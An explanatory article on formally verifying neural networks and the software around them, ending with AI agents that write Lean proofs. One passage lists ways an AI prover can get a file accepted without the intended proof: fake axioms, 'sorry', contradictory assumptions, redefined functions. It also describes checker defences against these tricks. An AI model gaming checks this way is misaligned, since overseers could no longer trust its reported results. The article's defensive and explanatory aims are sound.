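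Researchers tested neural network verification on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in a version where 45 small networks replace a large lookup table. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the two aircraft involved, and five outputs that score possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking the properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property held in 139 combinations and was violated in 47.

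Those runs were part of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that started in 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Almost a third of the problems come from safeNLP, a benchmark with tiny networks. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN settled 91%. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

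| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
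| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine difficulty. The largest network in the table, VGG-16, has no unsettled problems, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change, which presumably leaves most neurons with a fixed sign. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a basic method could already verify, so the tool would settle a larger share of ordinary images. On the other hand, the winning team proposed seven of the main track's 24 benchmarks.

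SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits, so its results show roughly how much splitting contributes. It refuted 1,007 properties, nearly as many as the winner, but proved only 544. So most violations in these benchmarks are easy to find, and most of the proofs seem to need more than one round of bound propagation.

"Proved" also has a weaker meaning here than in Lean or Isabelle, because no small checker confirms the result. The verifier is a large program, and users have to trust all of it. Ladner and colleagues list 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems with no such answers, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

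A team loses points for a wrong claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed images on which an attack succeeded, so a tool that always output "robust" would probably have scored just as well. The designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. In the long term, the organisers want to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check.

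### Aircraft, vehicles and medical devices

Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that estimate from sensor readings how much longer an aircraft part will last, hoping that proofs will help such software gain approval. One group of properties limits how far the estimate may move when between 2 and 16 readings vary by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to change in the right direction or to lie in an expected range. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and refuting 17.

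Networks that take camera images are harder to verify, because the set of pictures that a camera could take from, say, two metres left of a taxiway has no simple description in pixels. One benchmark therefore puts an image generator in front of the network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The generator produces a picture from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing the surroundings. Together, the generator and the steering network form a single network with four inputs, so a tool can cover a whole range of positions and headings. The property to prove is that the steering output stays close to a simple linear formula. The winning tool proved 59 of the 60 cases and refuted the other. These proofs hold only for pictures that the generator can produce, so they don't cover a snowy taxiway if the generator cannot produce snow.

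In a similar benchmark for road vehicles, one network generates a picture of a car at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate has to stay within a range slightly wider than that of the input distance. This requirement held in 8 of 21 cases and failed in 12, and one case was unsettled.

The traffic-sign results in the table are worse. The three networks label between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly. The benchmark tests each network on three images and five limits on how far each pixel value can change, the smallest being one step, for a total of 45 cases. No tool proved any of them, and in 36 the winning tool found an altered image that violates the property.

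Galois describes checking networks for automated insulin pumps against known facts of physiology. One such requirement might be that more insulin never raises the predicted glucose level. As with the Collins properties, an expert can write this requirement down without describing everything the network should do.

### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, networks with "attention" layers that multiply pairs of quantities which both depend on the input. A product needs its own bounds. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then qk ≤ q and also qk ≤ k. An earlier method always used the same one of these two bounds. The smaller of them is tighter, but its graph has a bend, and carrying such bends through many layers makes the number of cases explode. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*,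 rewrite it with the identity

min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k)

and then apply the methods that already exist for ReLU. They tested this on ten small models that classify the sentiment of a text, and got tighter bounds on most of 1,400 tasks at some cost in time. They still describe the verification of transformers as being "at a very early stage".

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves bounds on how far single layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, can differ from the simplified replacements that researchers use to interpret the model. Verifiers could not handle the full model, so the paper builds a separate region of inputs for each layer from the values that reworded sentences produce there. The bounds therefore don't combine into a guarantee that runs from a sentence to the model's output.

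To prove that a language model is harmless, someone would need a formula H(p, r) that is true exactly when r is a harmless response to the prompt p. The theorem would then be that H(p, r) holds for every prompt p and every response r the model can produce to p. Nobody has such a formula. Whether instructions for growing bacteria are harmful, for example, depends on the species, the reader and what the reader already knows. Another learned model could compute H, but the theorem would then be about that model's classifications, including its mistakes.

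Proving local robustness does not show that a model avoids harmful answers. The property covers only the neighbours of one prompt, and two dangerous requests may have no words in common. A model that gives the same harmful answer to every rewording of a question also counts as robust. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest reinterpreting robustness for generative models as a requirement that similar inputs lead to similar content, but someone would still have to define when two essays are similar.

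Even with a formula for H, language models would be far too large to verify. The networks with transformer layers in the competition's main track have at most 68 million parameters, while Dolcetti and colleagues say recent language models have hundreds of billions, over a thousand times as many. A language model also runs once for every word or piece of a word it writes, taking its own earlier output as input, so a proof about a response of 500 pieces would have to cover 500 runs in sequence.

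*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues for another approach, which uses formal language theory to work out what a given network architecture can and cannot compute. This could rule out some abilities for a whole class of models, but it wouldn't establish what a particular trained model will write.

Proof is feasible for a small classifier that screens text on its way to a language model. In safeNLP, a separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons sorts the lists into two classes. One version is meant to recognise users asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each such question, the designers generated rewordings, from misspellings to full paraphrases, and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The property to be proved is that the network assigns every point in the box to the right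 class. The best tools could solve all 1,080 problems, but the property held in only 418. Even in those cases, the proof covers the small network and not the model that produces the numbers, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

### Rounding errors

Most of these proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the small network above, y > 0 whenever b > 0, because y equals either 2b or a + b. If a = 1 and b = 0.00000001, both 1 + b and 1 − b round to 1 in the common 32-bit format, so the computer returns y = 0 and the running program violates the property. Local robustness is also a strict inequality, and it can fail in the same way when two classes have almost equal scores. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT showed that an attacker could exploit this by constructing images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had declared it robust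 for those inputs.

The result can also change from one machine to another. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms, and different software libraries and processors add in different orders. A counterexample found on one machine may therefore fail on another.

VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the answer as evidence against a tool that claims a proof. In a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and two other tools reported 17 refutations each. Because 34 and 17 add up to 51, the tools must have disagreed on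 at least one property, probably because of rounding, and no tool lost points for it.

One defence against rounding errors is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up during the proof, so that the computed range also contains whatever the rounded network could return. The developers of the verifier PyRAT claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they don't extend the claim to the graphics processors it uses for larger networks. Engineers can also prove a stronger property than they need, such as that the winning score leads by at least 0.001, provided they can show that rounding never changes the lead by that much. A network that computes entirely in whole numbers avoids rounding, as long as no number grows too large for its format.

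The competition organisers fix the exact version of the software that runs the networks. This makes their verdicts repeatable, but it gives no assurance to a hospital that installs a different version. For that hospital, the proof also depends on whether the installed software computes the network correctly.

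## Verifying the software that runs the model

A proof about a neural network concerns a mathematical function, and the hospital runs a program that should compute this function. In the infusion system, a file parser reads the trained parameters from disk. A graph compiler takes the network, written as a graph of operations on arrays of numbers, and produces a faster graph. Numerical kernels, which are small programs for a graphics processor (GPU), carry out the operations. They are unrelated to operating-system kernels such as seL4. The operating system may run on a hypervisor, which lets several operating systems share one computer. The parameters come from training code, which for a large model runs on thousands of GPUs.

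| Layer | What an error or an attacker could do | Property that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| File parser | A malformed model file overwrites memory and runs an attacker's code | The parser stays within its own memory and accepts only files that fit the format |
| Graph compiler | An optimisation changes the output for some inputs | The old and new graphs give the same output for every input |
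| Numerical kernel | A loop skips the last row of a matrix, or two threads overwrite each other's results | The kernel computes its formula, in whatever order the threads run |
| Distributed training code | GPUs fail to combine their results, and training continues with wrong numbers | The parallel computation equals the same computation on one device |
| Operating system | A hijacked program writes to the pump's port | Each program can reach only the memory and devices assigned to it |
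| Hypervisor | An attacker breaks out of one virtual machine into another | Each virtual machine can reach only what belongs to it |

The parser is an easy target because people download model files from strangers. Python's pickle format can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file, so an attacker doesn't need to find a bug. Formats that hold only data avoid this problem, but their parsers can still have bugs. Suppose a file gives the size of a table as 65,536 by 65,537 numbers, and the parser multiplies the two in 32-bit arithmetic. The product, 4,295,032,832, is too large for 32 bits and wraps round to 65,536. The parser reserves space for 65,536 numbers and then copies in far more, overwriting adjacent memory. In 2024 Neil Archibald of the software company Databricks reported flaws of this kind in code that reads GGUF, a common format for language models.

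A proof of memory safety would rule out such flaws, and engineers don't have to write the proof by hand. Microsoft's EverParse generates a C parser from a description of a format, along with a proof that the parser accepts exactly the inputs that fit the description. Microsoft has used it to parse network messages in its Hyper-V hypervisor.

### Proving a compiler correct once

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France wrote largely in Rocq. It comes with a proof of what Huang and colleagues call semantics preservation. If CompCert compiles a C program whose behavior the C language defines, the compiled program does only what the C program allows. The theorem covers every such program, so users don't have to prove that their own programs were compiled correctly.

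The proof treats a running program as a sequence of states, each consisting of the variables' current values and a position in the code. Some steps also produce an event visible from outside, such as a command to the pump. The compiler might replace r × 4, which calculates the motor steps, with a shift of r's binary digits two places to the left.

1. Two states "match" if both programs are at the same position and every variable has the same value in both.
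2. The programs start in matching states.
3. Suppose the states match and the original program takes a step. If the step is the multiplication, the compiled program shifts instead. Shifting by two places multiplies by 4, so the new states match too. All other steps are identical in both programs.
4. By induction, the states match throughout, and both programs produce the same events in the same order.

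If the compiler replaced r ÷ 4 with a shift to the right, step 3 would fail. In C, −6 ÷ 4 gives −1, but shifting −6 two places to the right normally gives −2.

Real translations need a looser definition of matching, since the compiled program may take several steps for one step of the original, or none. In the last case, the proof must also show that the original cannot keep taking steps forever while the compiled program takes none. CompCert compiles C to assembly language through a series of translations, and their proofs combine into a proof for the whole chain.

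CompCert's correctness theorem does not cover C programs with undefined behaviour, such as writing outside an array. CompCert also compiles only C. It would suit the dose check and the pump firmware, but machine-learning runtimes are mostly C++ and GPU code.

### Checking the output of each run

A proof that a compiler is correct has to change with the compiler, and machine-learning compilers change constantly. In 1998 Amir Pnueli and his colleagues proposed leaving the compiler unverified and checking its output after every run, a method they called translation validation. The checker gives the original and compiled programs the same symbolic inputs and works out a formula for each output. For an input r, the original might compute r × 4 and the compiled program might shift r left by two bits. A solver then searches for a value of r that makes the results differ. If none exists, the two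 programs are equivalent, whatever bugs the compiler contains. If the solver runs out of time, the engineer can compile again with fewer optimisations.

Loops make this harder, because a formula for an unknown number of repetitions has no fixed length. The checker has to pair up the loops in the two programs and prove that each repetition preserves the match.

The tool that verifies the compiled seL4 kernel checks the compiler's output, so the compiler itself doesn't need a proof. CompCert uses the same method when it decides which variables to keep in the processor's registers. An unverified routine makes the assignment, and a checker that has been proved correct accepts or rejects it.

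### Rewriting tensor graphs

Graph compilers work on tensors, which are arrays with any number of axes. A list has one axis, a table has two, and a batch of colour photographs has four. The compilers speed up a network with rewrite rules, each of which replaces one group of operations with another that takes less computation. XLA, a compiler that the main machine-learning toolkits can use, has 175 such rules in its algebraic simplifier. Its developers had relied on unit tests and on restricting the rules to cases they were sure of. One comment in the code, about merging two kinds of padding, reads "we cowardly refuse to think about it". In *TensorRight*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) set out to prove the 175 rules correct.

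A rule can be right for lists and wrong for tables. Arora and colleagues give an example that starts either with the first half of the entries along each axis, rounded up, or with every second entry. Both versions then write zeros wherever all the indices are at least 1, counting from 0. From the list a, b, c, d, the first version takes a, b and the second takes a, c. After the zeros, both are a, 0. The table

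```
a b c
d e f
g h i
```

gives a different result. The first version keeps a, b, d and e, and the second keeps a, c, g and i. Only the last of the four has both indices at least 1, so zeros replace e and i, but b still differs from c. A proof for one axis would have approved a faulty rule.

A tensor can have any number of axes, so no tool can check every case one by one. TensorRight therefore computes a bound k for each rule. If the rule fails for some tensor with more than k axes, it also fails for one with at most k. The bound exists because a rule contains a limited number of conditions and lookups, so a counterexample needs only a few axes. An SMT solver then checks the cases up to the bound, treating the length of each axis and all the entries as unknowns. For 110 rules, a single case was enough.

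TensorRight's language could express 121 of the 175 rules, and Arora and colleagues proved 115 of those. Of the proofs, 108 took under a second each, and the slowest took about 23 seconds. PET, the closest earlier automatic system, could verify 16 rules, and only for tensors of fixed size. Most of the rules that sum over an axis needed a hint from a person. TensorRight cannot express the 29 rules that depend on how numbers are laid out in memory. It also treats fractions as exact, so a rule it has proved can still change how results are rounded.

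The evaluation describes no wrong rule in XLA, but it found some that were narrower than necessary, including the one with the "cowardly" comment. That rule concerns convolution, in which a small window of weights slides over an image. A padding step may first put zeros between the pixels, and the convolution may then spread them further apart. For example, if the padding puts two zeros between neighbouring pixels, they are three places apart, and if the convolution then doubles all distances, they are six places apart. XLA did not merge the two steps in such cases, and TensorRight proved the general formula for merging them.

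Like CompCert's theorem, these proofs hold for all future inputs, so nothing needs checking at each compilation. But they apply to the rules as Arora and colleagues wrote them in TensorRight's language, and XLA runs a C++ version that could differ.

### Checking a training plan

In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) instead check the output of each run, an execution plan that states which GPU computes what during one round of training and when the GPUs exchange results. They found 79 bugs in this parallel logic in the records of three training systems.

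Suppose a layer has to compute ac + bd, and two GPUs share the work. One computes ac, the other computes bd, and a communication step called AllReduce adds the results and gives both GPUs the sum. With a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 4, they compute 3 and 8, and both receive 11. If a programming error skips the AllReduce, one GPU continues with 3 and the other with 8. The program doesn't crash, and engineers may not notice the error for weeks. Comparing the numbers with those from a smaller run doesn't help much, because rounding makes parallel and serial runs differ slightly even when the work is split correctly.

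TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols and uses exact arithmetic, so rounding can't hide a fault. The specification is the same model running on a single imaginary device. In the example, the tool tries to prove that each GPU ends up with ac + bd. If the AllReduce is missing, the solver finds values for which this is false.

A formula for a whole language model would be far too long for a solver, so TrainVerify cuts both versions of the model into matching stages and checks each stage, assuming its inputs are correct. If every stage passes, the two versions are equivalent from end to end. TrainVerify can also shrink the tensors because every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, so a product of 2-by-2 matrices can stand in for one with thousands of rows. Shrinking the matrices further would be unsafe because each sum would have only one term, and the check could miss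 errors in addition. Lu and colleagues prove that equivalence on the small tensors carries over to the full-size ones.

On a 32-core machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory, the check took about 12 minutes for the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It took 8 hours for the version with 405 billion, in a plan for 8,192 GPUs, and 9 hours for DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. According to Lu and colleagues, training Llama 3 took about three months and $100 million, so an 8-hour check beforehand seems worthwhile.

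TrainVerify caught all 14 real bugs that its developers recreated in plans for the small Llama model, each within a minute. It also found three new kinds of faulty plan in nnScaler, the training framework it is built on. In one, several GPUs each received a piece of a long text and numbered its words as if the piece began the text, so the model would have treated the middle of a document as its start. The other two had done no damage in the cases observed.

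TrainVerify's guarantee has gaps that a user could overlook. TrainVerify takes both the single-device model and the parallel plan from nnScaler, so it could miss an error that nnScaler makes in both. Someone also has to define each operation for the solver, which took 32 hours for 40 operations, and TrainVerify assumes those definitions are correct. Engineers training models like DeepSeek-V3 often limit which machines may process a given piece of text, to reduce communication. The plan then intentionally differs from the model, and TrainVerify checks it with the limit removed. TrainVerify doesn't cover the numerical kernels, the communication libraries or memory buffer management.

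### Kernels and inference runtimes

After training, engineers often move a model to another framework that runs it faster. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (March 2026) describes a way to check that the two implementations agree. Earlier tools such as Scalify apply known rewrite rules to both computation graphs until the graphs match, but if a rule is missing, two equivalent graphs may never match. The new method therefore searches for new rules during the check.

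Verifying GPU kernels has become more pressing now that companies have language models write them. Tests can easily miss faults because a kernel must handle many combinations of size, shape and number format. Faulty kernels for softmax, a standard operation that turns scores into proportions, have passed KernelBench, a common test set for machine-written kernels. In October 2026, researchers presented an equivalence checker for GPU kernels that lets an engineer compare a fast kernel with a simple, readable one. It handles convolutions, matrix multiplication and several forms of attention, and it works whether a person, a compiler or a language model optimised the kernel.

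Other researchers want to bring the network and its proofs into one system. Engineers usually export a network from PyTorch to a file and give the file to a separate verifier, with no guarantee that the verifier interprets it as PyTorch does. In *TorchLean* (2026), the network is a Lean program, and the same definition is used to run and verify it. *TorchLean* also defines finite-precision arithmetic, so its theorems can account for rounding. When the network runs on an Nvidia GPU, the computation leaves Lean through a marked interface, and the code outside Lean must be trusted without proof.

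*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, an online book, makes a similar distinction. Its proofs establish that the gradients used in training are exact derivatives. The GPU program has a weaker status, "by construction", because software generates it automatically and nobody proves it correct. The word "verified" can mean even less than this. Hesper, a GPU framework written in Lean, already runs a language model with two billion parameters. Its developers call it verified but also label it alpha, and the checks in their introductory example only prevent mistakes such as adding a whole number to a floating-point number.

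No widely used inference runtime seems to have a proof that extends from the model file to the GPU's output. Such a proof would show only that the runtime computes the model faithfully. If the infusion model learned from records that mixed up pounds and kilograms, a verified runtime would reproduce its overdoses exactly. TrainVerify wouldn't catch the error either, because the parallel plan and the single-device model would learn the same thing from the same records. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy institute RAND, lists 31 classes of weaknesses that originate in the model, most of which differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws.

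### Isolating the model with seL4

The operating system is usually Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project to verify about 1,200 of them, the part that opens a WireGuard network connection. For the infusion pump, it is more practical to assume that Linux, the runtime and the model may all behave incorrectly, and to isolate them from the rest of the system.

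seL4 is small enough for a full proof because it does little more than run programs, pass messages between them and control access to memory and devices. Drivers and file systems run on top of it as ordinary programs. The proof of functional correctness compares the kernel's C code with a specification in Isabelle, which defines the effect of every request that a program can make. As in CompCert's proof, states of the two must match step by step. The resulting theorem is that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow, so no request, however malformed, can crash the kernel or make it run an attacker's code.

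Proving isolation requires further theorems. To use an object on seL4, such as a page of memory, a program must hold a capability for that object. A capability is a token that the kernel stores and programs cannot forge. The integrity theorem states that a program can change only what its capabilities permit. The confidentiality theorem states that a program cannot learn what it has no right to read. This theorem does not cover timing, so a program might still infer something from how long operations take.

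In the infusion system, an engineer could set up three compartments.

- The model, its runtime and Linux run in a virtual machine. They can send proposed rates to the dose check, and have no capability for anything outside the virtual machine except that channel.
- The dose check can receive proposals and send approved rates to the pump driver.
- The pump driver is the only program with access to the pump's port.

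Suppose a malformed model file lets an attacker take over the first compartment, including Linux. The attacker tries to write to the pump's port, but the port's address isn't mapped there, so the processor stops the instruction and hands control to seL4. The attacker then asks seL4 to map the address, and seL4 denies the request because the compartment lacks the capability. The attacker can't access the limits lo and hi either, for the same reason. The attacker can still propose any rate through the permitted channel, but the dose check treats it like any other bad proposal.

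In a system built this way, proofs that cover seL4, the dose check, the pump driver and the pump itself are enough to guarantee the limit on the dose, however badly the largest and least reliable part behaves. Dolcetti and colleagues write that a system can be declared safe only if all its components and interactions are safe. That is too strict for the dose limit but still true for other requirements, since isolation does not make the model choose a suitable rate.

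The theorems assume that the engineer assigns the right capabilities. If the model's compartment mistakenly receives a capability for the pump's port, seL4 will correctly allow the model to set the rate. The theorems also don't guarantee that the dose check runs on time. The earlier proof about the total dose needs a decision every Δ hours without fail, so the engineer has to give the dose check priority over the model. Otherwise, a busy model could delay the check.

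How much of seL4 has been proved also depends on the processor. The fullest set of proofs, including both isolation theorems and the check of the compiled code, covers versions for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. For 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, the proofs stop at the functional correctness of the C code. Versions that run virtual machines have a proof of functional correctness on Arm, but their isolation proofs have lagged behind, which matters for a design that runs Linux in a virtual machine. The established proofs also assume a single processor core. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists proofs of security and functional correctness for mC2, a research kernel designed at Yale to run on several cores. Among commercial hypervisors, it lists functional correctness and safety for Hyper-V, and functional correctness and security for PikeOS.

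To save time, the GPU reads and writes main memory directly, bypassing the protection that restricts ordinary programs. A hijacked driver could therefore use the GPU to overwrite the dose limits. seL4's proofs assume that such devices are absent, trusted or confined by a separate hardware unit that restricts their access to memory, which someone must configure correctly. To avoid relying on this assumption, an engineer can put the dose check and the pump driver on a separate small processor, connected to the model's computer by a cable that carries only proposed rates. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes physical separation on a larger scale, with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and formally verified protocols between the separate parts.

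## AI systems that write proofs

People wrote most of the proofs described so far, and proofs about real programs take so long to write by hand that few programs have one. Language models can now do much of this work. In November 2026 the AI laboratory Google DeepMind published about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof about the encryption code of Signal, a messaging app. The laboratory says the whole project took four weeks.

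Nobody has to trust the AI agents that write proofs, because a proof checker examines the result. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes commitments that software agents cannot break, describes the division of labour as "The AI generates, and the checker filters." A model that gets 99 proofs out of 100 wrong can still be useful, since the checker discards the 99. But the checker establishes only that a theorem follows from its assumptions, so people have to make sure that it is the right theorem and that it is about the right program.

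### Turning a program into a theorem

A proof assistant can work only with definitions in its own language, so the program has to be translated first. A tool called Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean definitions. Rust suits this translation because its compiler normally lets only one part of a program change a piece of data at a time. If a Rust version of clamp overwrites x with the result, Aeneas can turn it into a Lean function that takes the old x and returns the new one, since no other code could have accessed x in the meantime. Where a calculation might overflow, the Lean function returns either a number or an error, and the proof has to show that the error never occurs.

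Engineers can also verify the compiled program directly. This requires defining, once for each type of processor, what every instruction does to the registers and memory. *VERINA* (2025) mentions LNSym, a simulator that does this in Lean for 64-bit Arm code. A proof about machine code doesn't depend on the compiler or on a translator such as Aeneas. But it is much longer, because a line of Rust can become a dozen instructions and the compiler discards the variable names and types that would help guide the proof.

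Next comes the specification. An agent can draft it from the documentation, the code and the existing tests, and a person reviews the draft. In Lean, the range property of clamp looks like this:

```
theorem clamp_in_range (x lo hi : Int) (h : lo ≤ hi) :
    lo ≤ clamp x lo hi ∧ clamp x lo hi ≤ hi
```

The first line introduces three whole numbers and the assumption that lo ≤ hi. The second line is the claim, in which ∧ means "and". A reviewer has to read these two lines and the definition of clamp, but can skip the proof that follows, however long it is.

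An agent should look for an input that violates a claim before trying to prove it. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), which concerns agents that design data systems, lets a design proceed to proof only if this search finds nothing. For the faulty clamp that copies x into a 16-bit variable, a solver would quickly find a value such as 65,541. Without that counterexample, an agent might spend hours trying to prove a false claim.

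### Searching for a proof

The agent drafts a proof and submits it to Lean. If a step fails, Lean returns an error and often shows what remains to be proved at that point. The agent revises the draft and resubmits it, perhaps hundreds of times.

A proof by induction can fail because the claim is too weak, as the proof about the total dose shows. The theorem is that the dose D never exceeds Dmax, and an agent would probably try induction with that claim. Suppose D ≤ Dmax at some decision and the check refuses the next rate. The pump is still running at rate p and takes τ hours to stop, so the agent has to show that D + pτ ≤ Dmax. This doesn't follow from D ≤ Dmax, however the agent words the step. The agent has to use the stronger claim D + pτ ≤ Dmax for the induction, which the check's rule preserves, and derive the original theorem from it.

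*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) presents CoCo-Prover, in which a router repeatedly selects which goal to work on next and how. It can leave a goal to mechanical methods, have a model write the proof directly, introduce a helper lemma (a smaller theorem that several goals can use), or abandon an approach that isn't working. Proofs about programs need this planning because each program has its own data types and definitions, and there is often no existing library of facts about them.

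Agents also waste effort by repeatedly proving similar things. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* cites CertiKOS, a verified operating-system kernel with 13 lines of proof for every line of code, and asks whether the recurring arguments in database proofs could be collected in a library for models to use.

A failed search for a proof doesn't show whether the program is correct. In the dose example, the first attempt fails although the program is correct. The search can also fail because the specification is too strong, as it would be for clamp without the assumption that lo ≤ hi, or because the agent runs out of time. Showing that a program has a bug requires an input that triggers it or a proof that the property is false, which the checker can verify like any other proof.

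### What the checker catches

Suppose a model writes that D + pτ ≤ Dmax "clearly follows" from D ≤ Dmax. A tired reviewer might let this pass, but Lean's proof checker, the kernel, rejects the step, however convincing the explanation, because none of its rules allow it.

The kernel checks a proof against a specification, but it has nothing to check the specification itself against. If the hospital's limit is 40 ml and someone types 400 into the specification, the agent can prove that the total never exceeds 400 ml, and the kernel will rightly accept the proof. *ProofStudio* (2026) uses the term "validation" for the missing step, checking whether the formal statement captures the intended requirement.

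An agent can also get a file accepted without proving the intended theorem, particularly if its training rewarded acceptance. For clamp, it could do so in several ways:

- It adds an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, saying that clamp always stays in range.
- It writes "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which produces only a warning.
- It adds the assumption hi < lo to the theorem. This contradicts lo ≤ hi, and anything follows from a contradiction.
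- It redefines clamp as a function that always returns lo, or redefines the symbol ≤ so that every comparison is true.

Someone therefore has to audit the file as well as run it through Lean. *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems for testing AI provers, rejects any proof that contains the word "axiom" and checks that the original definitions and statements appear unchanged and in order. Lean then confirms that no "sorry" remains. *AXLE* (2026), which describes an online service for checking Lean proofs, instead keeps the approved statements in a separate file and compares the agent's version against them. It permits only three axioms, all from Lean's standard library.

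The AXLE check has a known gap. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean reads the file, and such a program could insert a theorem that the kernel never checked. AXLE handles too many proofs to recheck everything from scratch, and it points to stricter tools such as Comparator and SafeVerify. These programs are also a security risk. *ProofStudio* cites a warning in Lean's official FAQ that opening a file or building a project can execute arbitrary code, so anyone checking proofs from an untrusted agent should do it on an isolated machine.

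Lean can also be wrong. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a kernel bug in the summer of 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. One defence is to check important proofs with several kernels written by different people. A talk from Lean (2026) lists kernels in C++, Rust and Lean, and points out that when two of them disagree, at least one has a bug. Using several kernels doesn't help with errors in the elaborator, the part of Lean that translates what people write into the kernel's language. The Ethereum Foundation explains that such an error can't make the kernel accept a falsehood, but the kernel might verify a different statement from the one intended.

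### Signal's encryption code

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's work on libsignal, the Signal app's encryption library, compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. The system, also called AlphaProof Code, consists of an agent that drafts specifications with human guidance, a Lean definition of the processor's instructions, and a team of agents that search for proofs. A proof counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it as a proof of the specification that people approved.

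Signal starts a conversation with a handshake, called PQXDH, in which two phones agree on a secret key. A procedure called the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the key. In a simplified version, each phone computes

kᵢ₊₁ = F(kᵢ) and mᵢ = G(kᵢ)

where mᵢ encrypts message i, and deletes kᵢ afterwards. F and G are functions that nobody can feasibly run backwards. A thief who copies k₆ from a phone can compute k₇ and all later keys, but cannot recover k₅, so earlier messages stay secret. This is forward secrecy. To lock the thief out of later messages as well, the phones sometimes mix in a fresh secret s that they have just agreed on, so that kᵢ₊₁ = F(kᵢ, s). Without s, the thief can't follow. Cryptographers call this post-compromise security.

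A proof about these formulas would not show that a program actually deletes k₅. Cryptographers had analysed the design of Signal's protocol as early as 2016, but Chaudhuri and colleagues describe theirs as the first proofs to connect protocol-level guarantees with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The argument has two parts, whose sizes are given in Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the compiled program, instruction by instruction, behaves as its specification requires. Most of the work therefore went into connecting the program to its specification, which is simple in principle but extremely tedious.

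DeepMind's line counts are not entirely consistent. The summary line of its announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", while the paper gives a more detailed figure of 6.5 million.

The Signal proof depends on about 26,000 lines that are trusted but not proved, which contain the specifications and the definition of the processor. There is one such line for every 250 lines of proof. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need six or seven working weeks to read them, and would have to know both cryptography and Lean. By comparison, the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude had written about 13 million lines of Lean to prove the theorem. That proof is twice as long as the one for Signal, but anyone who knows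 the theorem can check that Claude proved the right statement.

DeepMind's researchers reported a similar experience. They spent most of their effort on specifications, and Tom's Hardware quotes their conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Experts on the project reviewed every specification. The agents also audited the work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for human review.

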